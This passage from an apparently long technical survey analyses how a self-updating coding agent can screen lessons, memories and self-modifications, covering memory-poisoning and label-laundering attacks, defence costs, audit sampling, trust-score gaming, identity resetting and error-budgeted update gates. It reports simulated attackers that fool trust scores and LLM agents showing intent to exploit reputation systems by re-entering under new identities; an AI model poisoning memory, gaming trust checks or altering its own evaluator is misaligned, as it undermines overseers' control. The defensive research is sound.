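Full checks offer another way to avoid losing good lessons. The source label can set the default for a lesson, and a passed check can override it. In the running example, with 300 web lessons (10% bad) and 700 others (1% bad), an assistant that can reject lessons without checking them has these options, before the cost of the checks:

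| Policy | Net hours saved |
|---|---|
| Admit everything unchecked | 223 |
| Reject all web lessons, admit the rest unchecked | 553 |
| The same, but use 100 checks on the other lessons | 573 |
| The same, but use 100 checks on web lessons and admit those that pass | 643 |

Rejecting all web lessons is better than admitting them all, but it loses 270 good ones. Using the checks on web lessons recovers 90 of those.

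### When a lesson loses its label

A source label helps only if it stays with the lesson. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each new claim shifts the probabilities according to how reliable it seems. At first a model judged reliability from wording, so "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. Confidently worded false claims were rated 0.96 reliable on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged claims. Whoever writes a claim can therefore influence its rating. The result does not show how often real attacks would succeed, because Singh both wrote the false claims and built the system that rated them.

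Singh then capped each claim's reliability at a level set by its source, so that confident wording could no longer raise it further. In a simulation, four trusted claims established a fact, and up to 50 false claims from a source rated 0.2 contradicted it. The false claims never changed the stored belief, whereas ten were enough to change it under a simple majority vote.

The cap works at any volume if the source is rated 0.5 or lower, and it fails above about 0.55. When a fact has two possible values, the memory treats a claim with a reliability below 0.5 as weak evidence that the claim is false, so repeating the claim doesn't help it get accepted. But the same arithmetic blocks true corrections. When Singh sent accurate corrections through a source rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average.

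The cap failed when a trusted tool passed on false claims it had picked up elsewhere and the claims inherited the tool's rating. The attack then succeeded in 100% of trials, compared with 0% when the claims kept the rating of their original source. Singh simulated this tracking of original sources but did not build it.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, did build it, and calls the loss of a label laundering. It can happen when an agent summarizes a web page in its own words, when a trusted tool repeats untrusted material, or when several untrusted items agree and seem to confirm each other. Louck tested defences with eight models and measured how often the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as a payment:

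| Defence | Direct attack | Attack after laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Score each memory by its content | 0% | 68% |
| Track which memories it came from, using links that can break | 0% | 47% |
| Fix the label when the material arrives | 0% | 0% |

The successful defence labels each piece of material by the channel it arrived through, regardless of any claims in the text about its source. Anything the agent derives from several inputs, and any tool output, takes the label of the least trusted input. The agent can still act on untrusted material if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail, or if the user approves that specific action. The labels are stored in a separate record, so they survive when the memory software rewrites its contents. In these tests, the defence allowed every confirmed legitimate action that an undefended agent would have taken,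 and it needed no extra model calls.

Louck also tried to fix the content score by changing its threshold. When the threshold let every legitimate action through, 25.9% of the laundered attacks succeeded. Getting that rate below 5% meant blocking two-thirds of the legitimate actions. The test had only 27 legitimate cases, so the figures are rough, but they fit Karunanidhi's finding that the text often doesn't contain the information a screen needs.

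Fixed labels have limits too. They depend on the agent identifying each channel correctly. Louck's defence restricts only consequential actions, so an untrusted memory can still influence an answer, and a false number of playlists could mislead the user. The 0% rate for each form of laundering comes from 192 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 2%.

A two-stage scheme should keep each derived lesson in the tier of its least trusted source. Otherwise lessons can change tier even when nobody is attacking. If the assistant restated its 300 web lessons as its own notes and filed them with the 700 others, the share of bad lessons in that tier would rise from 1% to 3.7%, but the tier's checking rate would stay the same.

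### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Defences also process ordinary lessons, so they can do harm even without an attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this with four simple defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. Each version of the system answered 255 questions three times.

A filter for known attack phrases flagged nothing. A check of each message's source couldn't flag anything, because the conversations don't record sources and the system treated every message as the user's. A model that screened for suspicious messages before storage blocked 9 of 2,250. A model that judged memories when the agent retrieved them dropped 2.2% of them, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory.

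None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The model-based defences increased token use by 1.5% to 4.5%. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points from the retrieval defence. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from comparing two different answering models, and that the rest could be chance.

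Many mistakes don't show up in the accuracy figures. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified dropping them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the agent lost a correct answer. The retrieval defence used only a short extract of each memory, without the original message or the question, which may explain why it dropped so many harmless ones. It also rechecked a memory each time the agent retrieved it, so it could repeat the same mistake.

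Other defences have reduced performance far more. Bhowmik cites results from AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, in which false alarms from an attack detector cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

In a two-stage scheme, a good lesson that the screen wrongly flags gets a full check instead of being discarded. If a screen flagged 2.2% of the assistant's 1,000 weekly lessons, it would use 22 of the 100 checks, and the assistant could keep the good lessons among them. A screen that wrongly flags four in ten lessons would need more than 100 checks, however accurate the full check is.

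Source labels also have drawbacks. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested labels that stop untrusted memories from triggering important actions. Across six models with no attacker present, some requests needed an extra confirmation and some details were lost. Sometimes the agent asked the user for a detail it already had right. When it merged a user's statement with untrusted material, the combined memory became untrusted, and the agent asked again for something the user had already said. This happens because a derived lesson takes the label of its least trusted source, and an agent can avoid it by storing the user's statement and the untrusted material separately. Expiry dates removed true facts as well as planted ones.

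### Lessons that never get a check

Suppose the assistant uses all 100 of its weekly checks on web lessons. After a year it will have 5,200 results, but none of them will show whether the share of bad lessons among its other lessons has risen from 1% to 10%.

More results of the same kind can't fix this. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves, for systems that select a pool of items from a larger collection, that labels from inside the pool guarantee nothing about what the selection missed. The idea behind the proof is that two streams of lessons, for example, could be identical wherever the agent checks and different everywhere else. The agent would get the same results from both, so it couldn't use those results to work out which stream it has.

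Insurance companies face the same problem when they investigate only the most suspicious claims. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a model trained on those investigations can learn the wrong signs of fraud. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted risk. If ten claims arrive and the company can investigate one, the most suspicious one is still the most likely to be picked, but any of them could be. In simulations, a model trained this way seemed to learn the right pattern over time.

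Under this rule, the assistant would divide its checks in proportion to the number of bad lessons it expects from each group, which is 30 from the web and 7 from elsewhere. That gives about 81 checks to web lessons and 19 to the others. If its estimate for the other lessons is right, those 19 checks should find a bad one about every five weeks. If 10% of the other lessons are bad, the checks have an 86% chance of finding at least one in the first week.

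Proportional selection works less well for lessons that the agent considers almost certainly safe. If the agent rates a lesson as 0.1% likely to be bad, the lesson has only about a 0.3% chance of being checked in this example. A wrong rating could go uncorrected for years, so every tier needs a minimum checking rate that doesn't depend on the agent's ratings.

Random checks in the low tier will reveal a broken screen much sooner than they can confirm that a screen works. In the first table of this section, a screen that misses every bad lesson leaves ten bad lessons in the low tier and about 50 checks for that tier. Those checks have a 42% chance of finding at least one bad lesson in any given week. If the screen misses only 20% of bad lessons, as intended, about 0.2% of the low tier is bad. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is no higher than that would take about 1,400 checks that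 find no bad lessons, or 33 weeks.

### Testing travellers in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders with far too few COVID-19 tests for everyone who arrived. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the system Greece used to choose whom to test. Eva ran at all 40 points of entry from August 6 to October 30. In August and September, Greece ran about 5,400 tests a day, enough for roughly one in six arrivals.

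At least 24 hours before arrival, travellers filled in a form with their country and region of origin, age group and gender. Eva grouped them into types with similar risk, such as everyone from Madrid, and used recent tests to estimate how common infection was in each type. This was hard because only around 0.2% of travellers were infected and very few came from some countries. Eva used empirical Bayes, a statistical method designed for many small groups, which lets the estimate for each type draw on data from the others.

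Eva sent many tests to the traveller types with the highest estimated risk, but it also tested types whose risk estimates were imprecise. Bastani and colleagues explain that without these exploratory tests, Eva would have had no recent data on moderate-risk travellers after a few days, and would have missed a sudden rise among them. Eva calculated the allocation of these tests each day, and because lab results took 24 to 48 hours, the calculation included the information expected from tests already under way. An agent that sends lessons to human reviewers would need to account for pending reviews in a similar way, or it might use a whole day's exploratory checks on one unfamiliar source before the first result came back.

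In the peak season, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. In the off-peak season, the ratio was 1.36. Eva also found 1.3 to 1.5 times as many in the peak season as rules based on public figures for each country, such as cases or deaths per person. Greece did not run these methods side by side, so the comparisons rely on estimates of what the alternatives would have found.

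The gain is large for a rule that works mainly from broad groups, but more than two-thirds of infected travellers would still have entered the country undetected. Randomly testing 16.7% of arrivals would catch about 16.7% of infected travellers, and 1.85 times that is 31%. An agent that knows only which website a lesson came from should probably expect a gain closer to Eva's than to the eightfold gain in the first table, which assumed a screen that could judge each lesson separately.

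Eva's task was also easier in one way, because an infected traveller was unlikely to change countries to avoid a test, whereas an attacker can probe for the low tier and send lessons there. But it was harder in another way, because infection rates changed so quickly that old results soon went out of date and Eva had to keep collecting new ones. A coding assistant whose sources change slowly can combine months of random checks, so it needs fewer each week.

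## Should a source with a good record be checked less?

Eva had no history for individual travellers, but an agent can keep one for each website, user or publisher that supplies lessons, and check those with good records less often. Language models already tend to do this. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which checking a partner has a cost. Agents checked a partner less as its good record grew, while agents given the same prompt but no summary of past games checked far more.

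Checking good sources less frees checks that can catch more bad lessons elsewhere, as long as the good sources stay good. Suppose 800 of the coding assistant's 1,000 weekly lessons come from old sources, where one in a thousand is bad, and 200 come from newer ones, where one in ten is bad. Checking 10% of everything catches about 2.1 bad lessons a week. Checking only 2% of the lessons from old sources frees 64 checks for the newer ones and raises the total caught to about 8.4 a week. The assistant then misses about one extra bad lesson from the old sources every 16 weeks.

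There is some evidence that reputation tracks quality in skill libraries. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical security problems among the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh, compared with rates of up to 10.9% across all of another registry, ClawHub. The comparison is loose because the scan didn't cover the rest of Skills.sh. Up to 9% of the popular skills still had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as careless handling of passwords, so their popularity would justify checking them less, but not skipping checks entirely.

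### Dodge's plan for production lines

In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a factory inspection rule that lowers the checking rate after a run of good results. An inspector checks every item from a production line until i in a row are good, then checks each item with probability f. The inspector goes back to checking every item after finding a bad one. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) reviews this plan and its many successors.

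Dodge assumed that each item is bad with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that an item is good is then q = 1 − p. A cycle is one spell of full checking and the spell of sampling that follows it.

- Getting i good items in a row takes (1 − q^i)/(pq^i) items on average.
- Each item during sampling has a chance fp of being bad and getting checked, so sampling lasts 1/(fp) items on average.
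- A share 1 − f of those items goes unchecked, and a share p of the unchecked ones is bad. The number of bad items that get through per cycle is therefore p(1 − f)/(fp), or 1/f − 1.

If the inspector replaces every bad item found with a good one, dividing this number by the length of the cycle gives the share of bad items in the output:

p(1 − f)q^i / (f + (1 − f)q^i).

With i = 50 and f = 0.1, the plan performs as follows:

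| Share of items that are bad | Share checked | Bad share after checking | Average length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% | 0.09% | 10,050 items |
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.84% | 1,065 items |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 417 items |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% | 2,030 items |

The share of bad items left after checking never rises above about 2.2%, because a line with few bad items has few to let through, and a line with many is fully checked nearly all the time.

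### A supplier that waits

The 2.2% limit fails if the supplier can react to the inspector. A supplier that knows the rule can send 50 good items while the inspector checks everything, then only bad ones until the inspector finds one. On average the inspector finds the tenth, so nine get through, the same number per cycle as with steady quality. But the cycle now lasts only 60 items instead of 417 or more. In the long run the bad share is

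(1/f − 1)/(i + 1/f) = 9/60 = 15%.

The inspector checks 85% of the items in this case, and every item that goes unchecked is bad.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit even when quality is not steady, but a different limit from the one Dodge calculated. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, derived the limit for an inspector who checks each item with a fixed probability. Hryniewicz's formula for this limit agrees with the one above. If the inspector discards bad items instead of replacing them, the formula uses i − 1 in place of i, and the limit rises slightly, to 15.3%.

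The supplier in this calculation knows when sampling starts but can't tell which item the inspector will check next. If the inspector checked every tenth item, the supplier could send nine bad items and one good one forever. The limit also holds only if the inspector reacts to each result immediately. If each result arrived 20 items late, the same supplier would get 27 bad items through in every 80, or 34%. An agent that sends lessons to people for review would face these delays unless it held a source's new lessons until the results came back.

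The checks have to be accurate too. EDV's unanimous vote rejects about 17.5% of good lessons. Even a source that gave only good lessons would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of passing 50 votes in a row, so it would almost never leave full checking.

White (1965), in a paper on Markovian decision models for continuous sampling plans, calculates worst cases by treating inspection as a decision problem for an opponent, "Nature", that can submit bad items at will. Hryniewicz compares this opponent to an omniscient "evil demon" and notes that critics consider it unrealistic. The criticism is fair when defects come from a worn machine tool, but someone who publishes skills and sees which ones agents adopt can come fairly close to being such an opponent.

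Real sources may also be neither steady in quality nor deliberately hostile. In *Note on MIL-STD-1235 (ORD) Continuous Sampling Procedures for Markov-Dependent Processes*, Sampath Kumar (1983) showed that Dodge's limit is too low when bad items tend to follow one another, as lessons from one misread document might. Hryniewicz also describes a 1964 model by Hillier, in which quality suddenly drops and stays low. For i = 50 and f = 0.1, Hillier's formula gives a worst case of about eight bad items beyond what the 2.2% limit allows. A source that turns bad once therefore does limited damage, and the 15% arises only if the source can repeatedly regain its low checking rate.

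### Making trust slow to gain and quick to lose

At a 10% checking rate, about nine bad lessons get through for each one the agent catches, however the source times them. The agent can therefore limit the total by checking everything after a set number of catches. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proposed such a plan in 1945, after noticing that Dodge's limit fails when quality varies. Applied to the assistant, the plan would divide 1,000 lessons into 100 groups of ten and check one random lesson from each. If the assistant found a third bad lesson, it would check everything in the remaining groups. On average, at most 27 bad lessons (2.7%) would get through, provided the source couldn't see which lesson in a group the assistant had checked. For a steady source with 1% bad lessons, the plan would need about 120 checks per 1,000 lessons, compared with 155 under Dodge's.

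The agent could also lower the checking rate in steps. Hryniewicz describes schemes in which a run of good results earns the next lower rate and any bad result brings back full checking. Suppose the agent halves the rate after every 50 good checks in a row. A source would have to supply about 750 good lessons to reach a rate of one in 16. At that rate, 15 bad lessons would get through for each one caught. Each further halving would require twice as many good lessons as the one before, so whatever the rate when the source turned bad, its bad lessons would make up no more than about 2% of the total in the long run. But a website that supplies 20 lessons a week would need almost nine months to reach the one-in-16 rate, and the agent would check 200 of its lessons in that time.

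Losing trust quickly penalizes honest sources. Under Dodge's plan, a source with 5% bad lessons spends more than half its time under full checking. A 1951 revision returns to full checking only if a second bad item soon follows the first. This reduces the switching, but it lets a supplier that waits get 18 bad items through per cycle instead of nine, which raises the worst case from 15% to about 26%. Trust that fades with time creates a similar problem. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases shared by many agents, warns that fast decay lowers the reputation of honest members who are only temporarily less active.

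### Trust scores in agent systems

Trust scores in agent memory usually average a source's whole history, so a long good record protects a source after it turns bad. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested a memory system that scores each agent writing to it and blocks any whose score falls below 0.3. One simulated agent behaved normally for 100 operations, then spent another 100 writing content that contradicted the stored memories. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

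Most of the damage would come before the block, even though the drop looks large. If every bad write lowered the score by the same rule, the score would fall below 0.3 only after about 77 of the 100 bad writes. A good record ten times as long would let the agent make roughly ten times as many bad writes before the block. Under Dodge's plan with f = 0.1, nine bad lessons would get through on average, however long the record.

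Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, ran the best available test of whether trust needs continued checks. Small groups of language models discussed multiple-choice questions while one member argued for a wrong answer. The system scored each model on ten warm-up questions, then told the others how far to trust it. The attacker knew about the warm-up and answered those questions correctly. In one version the scores then stayed fixed, and in the other the system updated them on a random 20% of the later questions. The table shows how often the attacker turned an honest model's correct first answer into a wrong one:

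| Model | No trust scores | Scores fixed after warm-up | Scores updated on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores were much worse than no scores, because the other models deferred to an attacker that had earned a perfect record. Random updates removed most of that harm, but the attacker's average success rate of 22% was about the same as without any scores. Against an attacker that didn't build up a good record during the warm-up, fixed scores cut the average to 7%. Trust scores therefore helped against a source that was bad from the start, and random updates mainly kept the scores from doing harm when a source turned bad later. The experiment tested answers in a discussion, not stored lessons, and Abedini and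 colleagues didn't test an attacker that behaves well most of the time and misleads only on selected questions.

Agents can also pool their ratings of a source, so each one notices a change sooner. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that, in simulations, a shared rating system called Cairn detected 95% of agents that turned from good to bad, and that longer runs caught the rest. The ratings stayed accurate only while most raters were honest. As the share of dishonest raters approached half, the system began to flag nearly every honest agent as bad.

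### What a good record covers

A source's record on one kind of work can be misleading about another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied a program that gives each task to the agent with the highest estimated skill. When an agent had few results in a skill, the program also counted the agent's results in related skills, at a tenth of the usual weight. An attacker with perfect results in note-taking and no results in phone tasks took over the phone tasks.

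The low weight gave no protection because the attacker had no phone results to average with the borrowed ones. If it had B note-taking results with an average score of s, its estimated phone skill was 0.1Bs/(0.1B) = s for any B. Limiting how many results an agent could accumulate did not help, because a single note-taking result was enough. The loss from bad choices rose to 0.94, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best agent.

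Refusing to borrow for any agent without a direct result in the new skill brought the loss back to zero. An attacker can try to get around this by attempting one phone task and failing. With 24 perfect note-taking results counted at a tenth of the weight, its estimate would still be 2.4/3.4, or 0.71. The coding assistant would be safer keeping a separate record for each kind of lesson, so that 50 good notes about page layout don't reduce the checks on a script that changes a database.

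A trusted skill can also change after the agent has checked it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends tying trust to a fingerprint of a skill's exact contents, so an update doesn't inherit the trust given to the old version. It also advises marketplaces to give verified results more weight than download counts, which a publisher can inflate.

### Starting again under a new name

Under Dodge's plan, a supplier caught by the inspector gains nothing by changing its name, because newcomers start under full checking too. A memory system that gives newcomers some trust creates an incentive to change names. In Bhardwaj's test, new agents started with a trust score of 0.667, well above the blocking threshold of 0.3. An agent that misbehaved from the start ended at 0.048 after 200 operations, which suggests it fell below the threshold after about 19 bad writes. Four new identities could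 therefore do about as much damage as the agent that first behaved well for 100 operations.

Language models may think of re-entering under a new identity on their own. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed model-run agents in a simulated market and detected an intent to do this at a rate of 63.4%, although nobody had told them to exploit the reputation system. An agent with this intent might still not act on it.

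Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model when a reputation is enough to keep its owner honest. Cheating is profitable if the immediate gain exceeds the future income it destroys plus the cost of starting again. A good reputation raises both the future income at stake and the amount its owner can gain by cheating once. One remedy is a deposit that the owner forfeits after cheating, but deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can reduce the effort honest agents put into quality.

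An agent that reads public websites can't demand a deposit, but it can require good lessons before it lowers the checking rate. With i = 50 and f = 0.1, an attacker has to supply 50 good lessons for every nine bad ones that get through. If each good lesson saves an hour and each bad one wastes 20, the agent gains 50 hours and loses 180. It would break even at i = 180, but only if all the good lessons were useful. An attacker with a language model can write harmless but useless lessons with almost no effort.

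Checking new sources strictly also uses up the budget. Clearing two of them at i = 50 would take all 100 of the assistant's weekly checks, so most new sources would have to wait. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that a reputation score cannot remove every advantage of creating extra identities if it treats all participants alike. The assistant can limit that advantage by giving all unfamiliar sources one shared allowance of checks and holding any lessons the allowance doesn't cover.

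### How low can the checking rate go?

A minimum checking rate limits the damage from a source that turns bad, which would have no limit if the agent never checked. If the agent checks a fraction f of the source's lessons, an average of 1/f − 1 bad lessons get through before it catches one. That is 9 at a 10% rate, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%.

The minimum should also depend on the harm a lesson could do. If each bad lesson causes a loss L and the agent will accept an average loss of D before it catches a source that has turned, then (1/f − 1)L can be no more than D. The lowest acceptable rate is therefore

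f = L/(L + D).

Suppose the coding assistant sets D at 200 hours. If bad, 900 of its 1,000 weekly lessons would waste an hour each, 90 would waste 20 hours each, and ten could each destroy data that would take 2,000 hours to replace. The minimum checking rates are about 0.5%, 9% and 91%, for a total of about 22 checks a week. Because the limit applies to every kind of lesson, a source can't get around it by building a record on harmless notes and then sending a dangerous script.

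These minimums leave 78 checks for newcomers and for sources with poor records. But a data-destroying script from a good source would still have a 9% chance of going unchecked. A single loss matters more than the average for lessons like this, so the assistant would do better to check all ten such lessons, which takes only one more check a week.

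## How does the risk of error add up over many updates?

A minimum checking rate limits how many bad lessons go unchecked, but a bad lesson can also pass its check. Replays and held-out tests give noisy results, so a useless lesson sometimes looks good by luck. Researchers commonly design a test so that this happens at most 5% of the time. If an agent runs 100 independent tests like this on updates that are all useless, each with a 5% chance of wrong acceptance, it will accept five of them on average. The chance that it accepts at least one is

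1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

The agent can avoid this by setting an error budget, a limit on the probability of wrongly accepting even one update, and dividing it among its tests. For example, it could keep this probability to at most 5% by allowing each of the 100 tests a 0.05% chance of error. This works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

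An error budget covers only the updates that the agent tests. If the coding assistant checks 100 of its 1,000 weekly lessons and accepts the other 900 unchecked, it accepts any bad lessons among them, however strict its tests are. The method therefore suits kinds of update where the agent tests every candidate, such as changes to its weights or its harness.

### Any error, or a share of errors

An agent can instead limit the expected share of its accepted updates that are wrong. Statisticians call this online false discovery rate control, where "online" means the agent decides on each update before seeing later ones. If an agent accepts 400 updates in a year at a false discovery rate of 5%, about 20 of them could be wrong. With a 5% error budget, there would be at least a 95% chance that none were.

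Limiting the share of accepted updates that are wrong lets the agent accept more good ones, because many of these methods add to the allowance for later tests whenever a test succeeds. That limit is enough for short notes, but limiting the chance of any error makes more sense for a new stopping rule or a change to the weights, which affects every task.

The right limit on the share of bad lessons depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the running example, lessons stop being worth admitting when more than 4.8% of them are bad, so the usual 5% limit would be slightly too loose.

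### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has formally proved that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. Their procedure has five steps:

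1. The agent proposes changes and can screen them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves part of the error budget for this test before seeing any of the results.
4. It runs both versions on fresh examples and compares them pair by pair. It commits to the candidate if the evidence passes the threshold, and otherwise retains the current version.
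5. It records the result and the budget used, including for failed or interrupted tests, and continues from whichever version it kept.

The agent must not be able to change the evaluator or the record of the budget, since it could then approve anything.

The probability that the agent ever accepts an update that isn't an improvement is at most δ, the error budget, if two conditions hold. First, given everything that happened before test k, the test accepts a candidate that is no better than the current version with probability at most α_k. Second, the sum α₁ + α₂ + … never exceeds δ.

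The chance of a wrong acceptance at test k is at most the average value of α_k. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most δ because the α's never add up to more than δ. The agent can choose each candidate based on all earlier results, as long as the evidence for the new test meets the first condition.

If the agent doesn't know how many tests it will run, it can use the schedule

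α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k tests use a total of δ(1 − 1/(k + 1)), which is always less than δ. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

Wu and colleagues often test a candidate with a form of betting. Each comparison gives a number X between −1 and 1, the candidate's score minus the current version's. The agent starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each comparison, where λ is the fraction it bets. If the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. The agent can therefore check the results as they arrive and stop as soon as the stake reaches 1/α_k. With λ = 0.2, a candidate that won every comparison would need 17 wins to pass at the 5% level and 43 to pass the tenth test in the schedule.

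### What the gate gains and what it costs

Wu and colleagues first tried the procedure on a small numerical problem, in which a program adjusts how finely it divides an interval to calculate integrals. They could compute the true value of every setting, so they knew which changes were mistakes. The table shows the results of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, at the looser of two accuracy requirements:

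| Rule | Runs with at least one false commitment | Tasks solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test with an error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The full gate prevented the errors that screening alone made, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons and raised the final score by only about two points. Ordinary tests at 5% did just as well with fewer comparisons. At the stricter accuracy requirement, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the gate with less than a third of the comparisons. These results support a proper second test in some cases, but they give no reason to prefer an error budget over testing each change at 5%.

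The error budget and ordinary testing did produce different results in simulations with noisier evidence. The error budget reduced the share of runs with a false commitment from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. It also made the agent miss useful updates, which lowered final utility in all four settings, by about 4% when the best available changes were large and by about three-quarters when they were small. Nearly all the false commitments it prevented were to changes that had no effect. Under ordinary testing, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

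The gate missed these updates because the tests became stricter while the evidence for each stayed capped at 512 comparisons. For a change with an average gain of 0.10 per comparison, the chance of passing was 28.7% at the 5% level, 4.6% at the level of the tenth test and 1.0% at the level of the fortieth. The betting test is partly responsible, because it is better suited to larger gains. But even with the best possible test on 512 comparisons, the chance of passing would fall from 73.3% at the 5% level to 14.6% at the level of the tenth test.

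An agent that can collect more evidence loses much less. For a simpler test with a fixed number of comparisons, Wu and colleagues show that about

n = (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons are enough to detect an average gain μ with probability 1 − β. For a gain of 0.10 and an 80% chance of detection, this gives about 1,800 comparisons at the 5% level and 3,270 at the tenth test. After a year of 100 tests a week, the coding assistant would reach test 5,200 and need about 6,620. The permitted error would have fallen by a factor of 27 million, but the evidence needed would have risen less than fourfold. Even so, a budget that once paid for 100 checks a week would then pay for only about 27.

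If the assistant knew in advance that it would run 5,200 tests, it could give each an equal share of the error budget and need about 4,360 comparisons per test. It could save more comparisons by testing each week's notes together as one update, which would mean 52 tests a year. But a batch that is good overall could then pass with a few bad notes in it.

Testing an update on fresh data sometimes takes little time compared with producing it. Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on development data but showed no gain on fresh comparisons, so the gate kept the existing version. Each test took about 32 seconds, while training all the versions took about four hours. Testing will take relatively longer for an agent that must complete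 a long coding task for each comparison.

*PACE* (2026) argues against correcting for the number of tests. Its gate runs a betting test at the same error level for every candidate. A version with online false discovery rate control was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. The simulations by Wu and colleagues give this view some support. In a typical run, about 12 of the 40 proposals had no effect, and fewer than four of those would have passed the screen. If each of these had a 5% chance of acceptance, about 17% of runs would contain an error. The observed figure was about 4%, so the betting test evidently errs less often than its limit allows. But *PACE* offers no bound for a whole run, so an agent that makes thousands of updates would be relying on this margin.

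### Gradual decline through approved updates

An agent can also get worse without any test going wrong, if the tests tolerate small losses. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update approved software under a procedure agreed in advance. Drug regulators already knew the problem as bio-creep. If each new drug may be slightly worse than the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

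One simulation used two measures of accuracy for diagnostic software: the share of sick people it identifies and the share of healthy people it clears. The approval rule allowed an update to lower one measure by up to five percentage points if it raised the other. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72 over roughly nine approvals when the rule compared each version only with the latest approved one, but stayed at about 0.78 when it compared each version with every earlier approved one.

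Comparing updates only with the original version causes a different problem, because an update can beat the original and still be worse than a version already approved. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. Almost all of them beat the weak original, so the rule approved 42 updates on average and ended at 0.75, while rules that compared against all approved versions ended at 0.80.

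An agent that admits any lesson whose replay shows no clear harm could decline in the same way. If its tests can't detect losses below one percentage point, 20 lessons that each cost half a point could lower its success rate by ten points. Requiring a proven improvement over the current version, as Wu and colleagues do, prevents this except with probability δ. An agent that wants to accept neutral changes could occasionally test itself against a frozen older version.

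Feng and colleagues also tried to stop the tests from becoming ever stricter. Their rule limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, and a test's share of the error budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window. In their simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 time steps. Over 150 steps, that would permit about two bad approvals, so the rule does not preserve the lifetime guarantee. They found no automatic rule that kept the guarantee indefinitely without losing many useful updates, and suggested that human experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years.

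### Testing changes to a whole agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds Wu and colleagues' method into a larger system called SEA. Its gate runs the current and proposed harnesses on the same tasks and calculates a lower limit for the gain. It then subtracts a correction, because a new harness can change the data used to judge the agent later. The correction depends on how strongly the agent's changes affect that data, and a developer may not know how strong the effect is. The gate accepts a change if the result is no more than a set tolerance below zero, so small losses could again add up whenever the tolerance is positive.

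Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe, and notes that the gate may refuse changes indefinitely. With SEA's other mechanisms, one model solved 28 of 52 software issues instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. Those runs left out the gate for harness changes because it took too long, so they don't show whether it works.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, a paper first titled *Safe Harness*, look separately at the tasks an agent used to fail and those it used to solve. The overall gain from a change is at least

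F − (1 − z)R,

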